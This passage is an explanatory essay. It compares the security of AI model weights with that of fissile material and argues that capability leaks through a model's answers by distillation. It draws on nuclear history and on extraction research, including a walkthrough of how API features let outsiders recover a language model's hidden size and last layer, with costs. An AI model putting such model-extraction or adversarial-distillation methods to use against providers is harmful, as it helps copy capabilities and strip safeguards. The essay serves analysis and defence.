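# How AI Models Leak Capability Through Their Outputs, and Why Fissile Material Does Not

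## Model weights, the serving interface and the comparison with fissile material

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, billions of them in a large model, and they store nearly all of the model's capabilities. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. Fissile material is plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and a government that has enough of it has finished the hardest part of building a bomb. Writers on AI security often compare the two. Both are expensive to make and dangerous in the wrong hands, so both seem to need a vault, guards and a short access list.

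The nuclear industry has long experience of that kind of protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the nuclear industry's two basic strategies in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). "Defense in depth" surrounds a target with several independent barriers, so a thief who gets past one still faces the others. The "graded approach" keeps the strictest measures for the most sensitive targets, such as weapons-usable material. Both strategies can be applied fairly easily to a file of model weights.

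Guarding model weights differs from guarding fissile material once the owner puts them to use. A nuclear power station sells electricity, which contains no uranium, whereas a company that runs an AI model sells the model's answers, which a competitor can use to train another model.

### Who makes the comparison, and who rejects it

The non-proliferation specialist Irma Arguello makes the most literal comparison in *The Blind Spot in AI Governance*, calling model weights the "fissile core" of AI and arguing that they should be protected, not given away. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is more cautious in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. For now he prefers to compare AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and he wants a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. He writes that the most powerful systems may one day look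 more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and he already proposes strong security standards for weights.

Retellings sometimes omit that "may." A September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay says Amodei described the strongest models as such materials outright, at least in the Russian version, which Minval Politika published as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*. The essay also lists Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and CIA director John Ratcliffe among people who have used the nuclear comparison, then argues against treating nuclear governance as a template.

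Others compare AI with the finished weapon. *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, by Balakrishnan and McIntyre, reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton likened the open release of big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, the Harvard law professor rejects the argument that open weights will improve security as open program code has, objecting that nobody handled nuclear weapons that way. Ivo Daalder argues in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that governments forbid private companies to build or sell nuclear weapons, yet ask nothing of companies whose own executives call their technology comparably dangerous. Hinton and Lessig had in mind open-weight models, which anyone may download, so their remarks don't settle whether the comparison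 holds for a model that the public can query but not download.

It is also unclear which part of AI corresponds to uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, compares training to enrichment, a long industrial process that needs scarce equipment and turns a raw feed into something potent. The process runs on chips and the feed is data, so by extension the weights are the enriched product. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, instead compares high-end AI chips to fissile material, as the input for states to count and track, and treats weights as one more kind of sensitive information. This second comparison fits the physical facts better because a chip, like a kilogram of plutonium, can be in only one place at a time.

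Critics most often object that a file can be in thousands of places at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that once someone has access to weights, no physical constraint of the nuclear kind limits copying. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, grant that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs. But a country that helps another build a nuclear programme has to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders, and intelligence agencies notice, whereas nobody can do much to stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. They add that reactors can run without bomb-grade enrichment or reprocessing, which lets inspectors separate peaceful from military work. Models allow no such separation, since the system that helps a chemist with a new drug could help a terrorist with a neurotoxin.

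AI Frontiers' guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* goes further and rejects the non-proliferation framework altogether. It argues that the non-proliferation regime is an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. Chips come closest in AI, but smugglers already move them. Participants in a workshop written up by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) also insisted that the two technologies differ fundamentally, in part because states built the bomb while private firms build AI.

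Most of the objections that concern weights are about how easily a thief could copy the file and how hard it would be for a border guard to spot. Perfect security would answer them. Rebecca Gibbons raises a different objection in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks in September 2026. American nuclear doctrine demands "surety", meaning that weapons stay safe, secure and under positive control, and nuclear-armed states work hard to keep them in custody. By contrast, the business model of AI depends on rapid and widespread use. The AI Frontiers commentary similarly argues that profit gives companies a reason to make their models widely available. A developer could keep its weights perfectly secure and still sell access to the model to people it cannot identify.

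The comparison is still useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found that authors often use the analogy in ways that do not require the two domains to be alike. One such use is to warn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The vault seems to be a partial example. It protects the file and may be necessary, but vaults for fissile material were never used for a product that customers could learn from.

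### What leaves the provider's computers

A study by the research institute RAND on securing model weights describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Each weight is a number in a very long chain of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the chain predicts text well. After that they normally stay fixed, and serving a customer does not change them. The files can be terabytes in size, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls copying them trivial for anyone with unthrottled access.

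Some developers publish their models' weights. Others withhold them and, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA explains, let users submit inputs and receive outputs through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another. The serving interface is everything through which outsiders query a running model: chat products, APIs, and cloud companies that resell access. In the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, computer scientist Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it.

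When a user types a question into a chat product, the provider's software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sends them to computers that hold the model's weights in memory. The model uses the weights to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A five-hundred-word answer takes several hundred such rounds. The user receives the chosen tokens, but the weights, which are used in every round, stay in the data centre.

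In producing an answer, a model generates other information that providers release only in part or not at all. Some APIs return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens at each step. Many current models also write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Providers now mostly hide the trace, and some return a short reasoning summary instead. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, gives fear of copying as the likely reason Google's Gemini went so quickly from showing its traces to hiding them.

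A five-hundred-word answer from a model takes up about three kilobytes, so it would take more than 300 million such answers to equal a one-terabyte weights file. But a competitor does not need to rebuild the weights if it can reproduce the model's behaviour from its answers.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The term originally meant, more narrowly, training the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. Interconnects traces this sense to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. For example, after the words "the operator shut the reactor", a teacher might give "down" a probability of 70 per cent and "off" 20 per cent, and spread the rest over other tokens. A student in the 2015 sense learns all of those probabilities, while a student trained only on finished text learns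 just that the teacher's output was "down" in this case.

Let p_T(w) and p_S(w) be the probabilities that the teacher and student give to token w. A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities adjusts its weights to minimize −Σ p_T(w) log p_S(w) at each position, summed over the whole vocabulary. A student trained only on the teacher's text minimizes −log p_S(w*), where w* is the token the teacher produced. If the provider's software samples tokens from the model's own probabilities, the second quantity equals the first on average, because each token w appears with probability p_T(w). Text alone therefore provides the same training signal with more noise, so the student needs more text.

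Interconnects holds that the 2015 method is impossible through commercial APIs, which do not expose the right information, and that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what people now call distillation. Distillation in this looser sense is common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a widely used and legitimate method, and notes that leading laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A student model can also outrank its teacher. Interconnects says Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, once ranked ahead of the larger Opus, and credits much of this to good internal distillation from Opus.

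A laboratory that distills its own model has the weights, and so can obtain every probability and every trace, while an outsider has only the serving interface. Distillation by an outsider against the provider's rules, usually through disguised access, is called adversarial distillation. In its post, Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of it. Such an outsider can collect three kinds of data.

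Answers are the simplest kind of output to train on. The student model's developers send the teacher model many prompts, save the responses, and train the student to reproduce them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it suits skills that are visible in the finished text, such as writing working code.

Reasoning traces contain more information than finished answers because they include the intermediate steps. They are also what providers try hardest to hide. Even when they are hidden, a customer can ask a model to write out the reasoning behind an existing answer, and Anthropic reports such requests at scale. The resulting text is a reconstruction, which may be sound without being the reasoning that produced the answer. Whether that difference matters to a student model trained on the text needs to be tested by experiment.

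The teacher's judgments are the least obvious of the three, because the provider sends out only a score or a short verdict, which doesn't look like a leak of capability. The student writes its own attempts at a task, and the teacher grades them, often against a written rubric. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever the student did in the attempts that scored well. According to Interconnects, most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts. Those must come from the student, so a developer that uses a teacher's judgments still needs many chips of its own.

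Opinions differ on how much distillation matters, and both sides have a stake in the answer. Anthropic, which sells access to a model that competitors can distill and supports export controls on chips, claims that distillation lets them gain powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of independent development. Interconnects, whose author helped train the open model Olmo 3 partly on synthetic data, doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese laboratories' results.

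Keeping a model's weights locked protects the developer's lead over rivals, who must spend heavily to catch up without them, and its power to refuse dangerous requests. A company that runs its own model can block these requests and ban the accounts that make them, but it can't do so for copies that run elsewhere. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Distillation may not erode both protections at the same rate, since a student model that falls well short of its teacher commercially might still have learned something the teacher's provider would have refused to sell.

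How much of a model's value leaks through queries while the weight file stays safe? If the leak is large, must security rules cover the serving interface as well as the stored weights? The evidence comes from the nuclear record, theory about what a model's answers can reveal, training experiments, extraction campaigns that companies and governments have reported, comparisons of released models, and the text of the rules.

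## What the use of nuclear material has revealed

Nuclear electricity reveals nothing about how to enrich uranium, because it is identical to electricity from a coal plant. From a reactor's heat, an outsider can at most estimate how much plutonium is building up in the fuel. Analysts have watched the steam above North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon for this reason, but their estimates are rough and don't show how to make plutonium.

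The material is also hard to lose without anyone noticing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian material to weapons, treats eight kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. Its inspectors count fuel assemblies, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. Accounting is less precise in plants that handle plutonium as a powder or in solution. A plant that separates eight tonnes a year and measures to within one per cent cannot be sure of 80 kilograms, so someone who stole small amounts over a long period could go undetected. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai plant had recovered about 200 kilograms less plutonium than expected since 1977, a gap that officials attributed largely to measurement errors and losses in waste.

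Stolen plutonium is no longer in the store, so an accurate enough measurement would show the loss. When a competitor collects a model's answers, the weights file doesn't change, so there is no loss to measure. The provider's logs record the questions sent from an account, but not what the account's owner did with the answers.

Governments have nonetheless given away nuclear secrets or materials through bomb tests, warheads and reactor exports, and have lost designs to insiders. Some of these cases resemble distillation much more than others.

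### Fallout from bomb tests

A nuclear test in the atmosphere scatters debris around the world, and the mix of isotopes in the debris depends on how the bomb worked. Vannevar Bush, who had led American military research during the Second World War, headed the panel that reviewed the fallout from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. He later testified that the evidence showed the type of bomb and how the Soviets had made it.

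American scientists had another chance to study bomb debris in August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested the Sloika, or "layer cake", in which layers of fusion fuel and uranium surrounded a core. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) reports that a panel including the physicists Hans Bethe and Enrico Fermi assessed the debris within a month. The panel concluded that the bomb used highly enriched uranium instead of plutonium and that fusion had played a substantial part. It estimated the amount of uranium and speculated about the bomb's geometry. It could also tell that the Soviets had not used the new American design.

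Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out the design of the two-stage hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos early in 1951. A fission bomb explodes at one end of a heavy case, and its radiation compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel at the other end. The United States first tested the design on 1 November 1952, in a shot named Mike. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on the same principle on 22 November 1955.

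Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, argued that fallout from the Mike test may have revealed the secret of the hydrogen bomb to the Soviets. The explosion had exposed uranium to so many neutrons that previously unknown elements formed in it. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that competent Soviet scientists could have worked out from such traces that the bomb had compressed its fuel, which he called the "key to the whole business". He had written in 1952 that the American design came about through a series of accidents, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Russian project had taken a similar course. He also thought three years was about the right time to get from the fallout to a bomb. Bush and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had both urged delaying the test, testified in 1954 that they had expected the Soviets to learn from it.

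Bethe said he could not prove the claim. Hirsch and Mathews wrote that the information was available to the Soviets, but said they did not know whether anyone had used it. Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* reported "mixed reviews" for their account.

A Soviet physics journal printed a translation in 1991, hoping that the country's own weapons designers would speak out. Khariton, scientific head of the main Soviet weapons centre from 1946 to 1992, eventually gave his version with Adamskii and Smirnov in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996). Goncharov's chronology in *The Race Accelerates* is hard to reconcile with the claim that Soviet designers learned the secret from the American Mike test. A month after the test, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project, wrote that the Americans appeared to have tested something of the Sloika type, and he ordered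 every effort to finish the Soviet one. Mike was a different kind of bomb. In January 1954 the physicists Yakov Zel'dovich and Andrei Sakharov sketched a bomb with two separate stages, but their memo relied on hot gas for compression and did not recognise that radiation could do it.

That sequence weakens the Mike theory. Bethe thought the fallout revealed the idea of compression, but according to Goncharov, Sakharov had proposed compressing the Sloika with an atomic explosion as early as January 1949. Fourteen months after Mike, Soviet designers still did not know how to achieve it.

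A top-secret Soviet report suggests why the fallout had been of so little help. Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955), in *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, described their work on the American tests of 1954 as the first systematic study of its kind. Soviet scientists had caught only a trace of fallout from Mike, in March 1953. It measured about half a microcurie, and a thorough isotopic analysis needed about fifty. For the 1954 tests they sent aircraft with filters on flights totalling 390,000 kilometres over the Soviet Union and China, but the cloud was far thinner than they had predicted. They established that three of the American explosions were thermonuclear and judged all three similar to the Soviet test of the Sloika in August 1953. But the American bombs had two stages and the Sloika had one. So a capable laboratory, with much better samples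 than it ever had from Mike, did not identify the crucial two-stage design, which Soviet designers had by then found anyway.

Wellerstein and Geist reach the same conclusion from other declassified papers, which show that Soviet scientists were still unsure whether the American bombs worked on the same principle even after developing their own two-stage design. They add that the security services would surely have claimed the credit if they could, since doing so would have discredited Sakharov once he became a dissident. Chadwick's *The spark of the Super* (2026) also treats the Soviet and British advances as independent.

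American testing did reveal something that could be learned without chemical analysis. According to Goncharov, the turning point was the Bravo test of 1 March 1954, whose power made it clear that there was an effective way to build a large hydrogen bomb. Soviet designers had already given up one approach as impossible and knew that the Sloika would not scale well. That left only a two-stage bomb, and in March and April they worked out how radiation could make it work.

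The case that the idea leaked to Britain through fallout is stronger, although it rests on Bethe's word. He said British scientists told him in 1960 that they had found the idea in debris from the 1955 Soviet test, which the United States had passed to them for a second opinion. Britain tested its first fusion device in May 1957.

De Geer (1991), in *The Radioactive Signature of the Hydrogen Bomb*, doubted that signs of compression would have been enough to reveal the design. Swedish physicists had worked out on their own that the fuel needed compressing, but not how to do it. By 1962 anyone could estimate the compression in the Mike test from published data, yet outsiders did not learn the design until 1979. De Geer suspected that evidence in the debris that the two stages sat apart was more revealing. He still thought it highly probable that fallout analysis lay behind the quick spread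 of the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, but the Soviet papers, which appeared later, take away his main example.

Fallout is a weak parallel to distillation. The people who could analyze it already had fission bombs, reactors and first-rate radiochemists, and could get at most a hint about a design, which they then had to develop and build themselves. They also had no say in the experiment, whereas a competitor who distills a model chooses the questions, can ask as many as the provider will answer, and trains directly on the replies. Bravo showed that something was possible, and AI developers reveal the same kind of information when they announce a model, before anyone has queried it.

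The nuclear powers could also stop the leak of information without giving up their weapons. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 moved American, Soviet and British tests underground, and Teller later complained that the United States had lost a valuable source of information about the Soviets. An AI company could not stop releasing its models' answers in the same way, because those answers are what it sells.

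### Radiation from warheads

Plutonium and enriched uranium emit radiation all the time, so a warhead reveals information about its contents even in storage. The energies of its gamma rays identify the isotopes inside, and a detailed enough measurement can indicate how much material there is and how the parts fit together. In July 1989 the Soviet Union let American scientists place a detector over a cruise missile aboard the warship Slava in the Black Sea. The following year, Steve Fetter and colleagues reported in Science that they had identified both uranium-235 and plutonium-239 in the warhead.

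This makes disarmament harder to verify. An inspector needs a measurement to confirm that a government is dismantling a real warhead and not a decoy, but a good measurement is itself secret. International inspections are a particular problem because some inspectors come from states without nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids nuclear-armed states from helping those states acquire them.

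Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on how to verify weapons material without revealing secret measurements, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. Their solution was an "information barrier". A detector takes the full measurement inside a closed system, a computer checks it against agreed criteria, such as whether the object holds weapons-grade plutonium and more than a set mass of it, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light. The host still worries that the system might store or transmit the secret measurement, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged the light.

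Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in Nature in 2014 a way to check that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design, using the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. The host secretly preloads each set of detectors with the reverse of the pattern that neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would produce. If the warhead is genuine, the two patterns add up to a flat, uninformative result. If it is a fake, some of the pattern shows. The host can't cheat by preparing a special set for the fake, because the inspector chooses at random which set goes with a reference warhead and which with the one under test. The secret never appears in the detectors, so no computer has to hide it.

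Of the four nuclear cases, this one is technically the most similar to a model behind a serving interface. An outsider wants to learn something about an object, and its owner has to decide how much the measurement may reveal. But the outsiders here are a few inspectors admitted under a treaty, and they need to learn only whether the object is genuine, which is one bit of information. People pay for the information in an AI model's answers, so although a provider can withhold the reasoning trace or the token probabilities, it cannot reduce an essay or a computer program to a yes or no.

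### Reactors that make plutonium for their owners

Any reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel turns some of the uranium into plutonium during normal use, so whoever buys the reactor also gets plutonium. A large power reactor produces 200 kilograms or more a year. The plutonium is in spent fuel that is too radioactive to handle without heavy shielding, and extracting the plutonium takes a reprocessing plant.

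In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor at Trombay, near Mumbai, and the United States provided the heavy water. The reactor, called CIRUS, started up in 1960. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for IAEA inspections. Indian engineers built their own reprocessing plant nearby and separated plutonium from the CIRUS fuel. In 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India used the plutonium in an explosive device. On 18 May 1974 India set off a device containing the plutonium in the Rajasthan desert. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and maintained that it had kept its promise. Canada suspended cooperation within days and ended it in 1976.

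This is the closest nuclear parallel to distillation. By running the reactor as intended, India obtained the material for something its supplier would never have sold, and the only barrier was a promise about purpose. Many AI providers rely on a similar promise when their terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. However, India physically possessed the reactor, whereas a customer using an API does not possess the model. India also needed years and a second plant to turn the by-product into anything useful.

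Suppliers have since found a better protection than promises. Under an agreement the two governments signed in February 2005, Russia provides the fuel for the power reactor it completed at Bushehr in Iran and takes it back after use. Iran gets the electricity, and the plutonium leaves the country with the spent fuel. The arrangement has a gap, because spent fuel has to cool for years in a pond at the plant before it can be shipped. During that time its security depends on IAEA inspectors, who can count the assemblies.

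The return clause works because once Iran sends a fuel assembly to Russia, it no longer has the plutonium inside. An AI provider could by contract require customers to return or delete the answers they collected, but a customer could return them and still keep a copy. Nobody could detect the copy by counting, and if the customer had already trained a student model on the answers, deleting them would not remove what the student had learned.

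### Designs that left with people

Nuclear secrets have mostly leaked through people. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, passed the Soviet Union detailed information about the American atomic bomb. De Geer (2018), in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, reports that a former Soviet intelligence chief, Vladimir Barkovsky, told a conference in 1996 that he had collected papers from Fuchs in London in March 1948. These included a 1946 scheme by Fuchs and John von Neumann that used radiation to compress fuel. If Barkovsky's account is right, the Soviet Union had the critical idea four years before the Mike test. According to Goncharov, it didn't help much at the time because Soviet designers thought they could ignite the fuel more simply, so they made Fuchs's scheme their backup and never analysed it.

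The designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan took were of much more practical use. In 1972 Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up to enrich uranium in centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas very fast. In 1974 he helped translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge at the enrichment plant in Almelo. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, and soon took charge of the country's enrichment programme. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. By then Khan's network was selling centrifuge technology abroad, and Iran, Libya and North Korea bought it. In October 2003 Western governments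 intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February.

None of this happened through the use of Urenco's product. Power companies that bought its enriched uranium learned nothing about its centrifuges, however much they bought. Khan's case is closer to an employee stealing a model's weights, or the notes on how a company trained it. What happened afterwards resembles distillation, because Khan could sell the same drawings to three countries and Pakistan still had them. But building the machines was slower than copying the designs, because each buyer had to find special steels, precision parts and people who could keep the machines from flying apart. Libya never got a working plant. Someone who stole an AI model would not have to manufacture it in this way.

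### Rules on information and supply

After cases like these, governments came to regulate much more than the storage of fissile material. The IAEA's main recommendations on physical protection (INFCIRC/225) deal largely with guards, barriers and access. The fifth revision, from 2011, also recommends that states protect information whose disclosure could compromise those measures, and that they guard the relevant computer systems against tampering. A 2015 IAEA guide, *Security of Nuclear Information*, covers how states and companies should identify, classify and handle sensitive information. Both documents are mostly meant to help keep thieves and saboteurs out, so a guard schedule is a typical secret under them.

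Knowledge of how to make fissile material or bombs falls mainly under national secrecy laws and export controls. Secrecy laws have had limits even in the United States. De Geer's 1991 paper recounts how the government sued in 1979 to stop The Progressive, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after other details reached the newspapers, and the next year it declassified the basic principle.

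Export controls tightened because of CIRUS. The main exporting countries responded to India's test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines the IAEA first published in 1978 as INFCIRC/254. The guidelines apply to technology as well as equipment, and define technology as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, whether it comes as drawings or as a visiting engineer's advice. They exempt information already in the public domain. Buyers must also accept conditions on IAEA inspection, physical protection and transfers to third countries.

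In 2011 the group went further on enrichment, saying that suppliers should, as far as they can, avoid transferring design and manufacturing technology, and should sell plants only on terms that do not let the buyer replicate them. The trade calls this a black box. France already had such an arrangement under a treaty it signed in 2005 with Urenco's three governments. A joint company makes the centrifuges, and the French operator runs them without access to the technology inside.

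An AI company's serving interface is already a black box in this sense. The French operator's black box is secure because nobody can copy the centrifuge design from enriched uranium, but a model's answers may let others copy its capability.

The contrast between AI and nuclear power therefore holds for fissile material, which customers can use without learning how to produce it and which inspectors can count, but not for the nuclear regime as a whole. Some nuclear products gave buyers more than the seller intended, and the regime responded by controlling what buyers could learn and requiring them to accept inspectors and sometimes return the fuel. Proposals that copy only the secure storage of nuclear material leave out these controls. They would be difficult to transfer directly to AI, because a reactor export is a rare sale to a government that the supplier knows well, whereas an AI provider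 may have millions of accounts and only a name and a payment card for many of them.

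## Theory of what can be recovered from a model's answers

Someone who queries an AI model can sometimes recover a few of its weights, and can often train an imitation of the whole model. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying language models that grade text, distinguishes parameter extraction, which aims to recover the weights or the architecture, from functionality extraction, which trains a substitute whose answers resemble the original's. Distillation is a form of functionality extraction.

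Extracting all of a model's parameters from its answers would do as much damage as stealing the weight file, however well the provider guarded that file. An imitation may be less capable than the original, and the larger the gap, the more useful it is to guard the file.

### Solving for the weights

Extracting a small enough model takes only school algebra. In 2016 several cloud companies let customers train simple predictive models, and some let them charge other people for each prediction. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) showed that a buyer could reconstruct many of these models from their predictions.

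Their simplest target was logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and turns the sum s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Anyone who sees p can calculate s = log(p/(1 − p)). Each answer that includes p therefore gives one linear equation in the d weights and b, so d + 1 suitably different questions are enough to find them all.

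Suppose a lender's model has two inputs, income and debt, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant b to get a score s, and gives the chance of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−s)). An applicant with 0 for both inputs gets a 26.9 per cent chance, so s is −1, and b must be −1. An applicant with an income of 1 and no debt gets 73.1 per cent, so s is 1 and the weight on income is 2. An applicant with no income and a debt of 1 gets 1.8 per cent, so s is −4 and the weight on debt is −3. After these three answers, the buyer has the lender's model and can calculate any others without paying for them.

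Across six data sets, two of them synthetic, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most to copy a model, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service. The number of queries depends on how many inputs the model has, not on how much data trained it, so a model trained on a million purchased records can be copied as cheaply as one with the same number of inputs trained on a thousand.

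The researchers also attacked a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters. Its equations are nonlinear and no formula solves them, so the researchers searched for parameters that reproduced the answers, using the same kind of optimisation that trains a model. With 11,125 queries, their copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. The obvious defence is to return only the predicted class and withhold the probability. Even then, their copies of many kinds of model matched the originals on over 99 per cent of possible inputs, but the attacks needed up to 100 times more queries.

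These methods do not work on a whole language model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that language models are orders of magnitude larger than the networks these methods can recover, and that they contain operations the equations cannot handle, such as attention, which relates the words of a text to one another. The most exact attacks on neural networks also rely on changing an input by tiny amounts and measuring how the output changes, which is impossible with a prompt because it consists of whole tokens.

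### The last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues found that the last layer is an exception. Before choosing a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, usually a few thousand long. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights, W, to produce one score for every token in the vocabulary. A final step turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so there are far more scores than numbers in the hidden state.

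That mismatch reveals information about the layer. In a toy model with three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, every possible list of scores lies on one flat plane in three-dimensional space. Someone who plots enough lists will see the plane and can tell from its two dimensions that the hidden state has two numbers. The same pattern appeared at full size when researchers collected score lists from Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. Until they had about 2,048 lists, no new list was a combination of earlier ones. After that, every new list was.

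An outsider can also use the lists to recover W multiplied by some unknown square table G. The outsider cannot work out G from the outputs, because the model would give exactly the same answers if someone mixed up the numbers in the hidden state and adjusted W to unmix them.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned complete lists of scores. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the probability of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues showed that these two harmless-looking features together exposed the whole list. With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed that every size they found was correct.

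| OpenAI model | Hidden state | Cost of finding its size | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports in one sentence that the full extraction worked on all five models, but its results mark the last three as estimates because the team chose not to run that step. Measuring the cheap models took a few million queries, and measuring the GPT-3.5 models took up to 40 million. Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable to the same attack.

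Both companies changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. Carlini and colleagues do not list the changes, but they suggest possible defences, such as refusing requests that use both features at once. The attack is ten times cheaper with both, so that rule would make it more expensive without stopping it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and thought OpenAI was relying on the attack's expense to deter it. They wrote that removing the option to adjust token scores would stop the attack, but that customers use it for legitimate purposes such as blocking unwanted words. Their later paper, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), reports that by the autumn of 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave out token probabilities,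 and only for a handful of models.

The stolen layer is a small part of a model. Meta's open-weight LLaMA 65B has a hidden state of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its last layer holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layer before it. The last layer is a plain multiplication, so ordinary linear algebra is enough to extract it. The earlier layers are nonlinear, and an outsider cannot see their inputs or, because of G, their exact outputs.

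Even the remaining uncertainty in the last layer is expensive to reduce. Most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, which puts all hidden states on the surface of a sphere. The last layer stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, whose shape would resolve about half of what G leaves open. In their 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipsoid of a model with one million weights. They estimated that the necessary queries would cost about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights, sold at the price of GPT-4 Turbo. Fitting the ellipsoid to the answers would then take thousands of years on the 64 processors they used, though they caution against relying on this extrapolation. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models that reason, puts the computing for DeepSeek-V3, a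 Chinese model with 671 billion weights, at about $5.5 million, which is about a third of the query cost of recovering part of one layer of the hypothetical model.

Finlayson and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the leak did developers little harm, since knowing the size of the hidden state does not help a competitor improve its own model. They also saw a benefit, because the pattern in the scores identifies a model and lets customers check which one a provider is serving. Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs threaten developers more than distillation does. On present evidence, the attacks are a much smaller threat than distillation. Any extension of them to deeper layers would change that, but nobody has published one.

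### The distillation objective

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that what a model knows should be thought of as a mapping from inputs to outputs, rather than identified, as it usually was, with the values of its parameters. A model of a different size and shape can learn this mapping, so distillation does not need the teacher's weights.

Their method uses the probabilities that the teacher gives to wrong answers. A picture of a BMW has a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being mistaken for a carrot, and the ratio between the two contains information about how the teacher generalises. A label that reads "car" contains none of it. Since such probabilities can be as small as one in a million, Hinton and colleagues flattened them. If the teacher's score for option i is z_i, its flattened probability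 is

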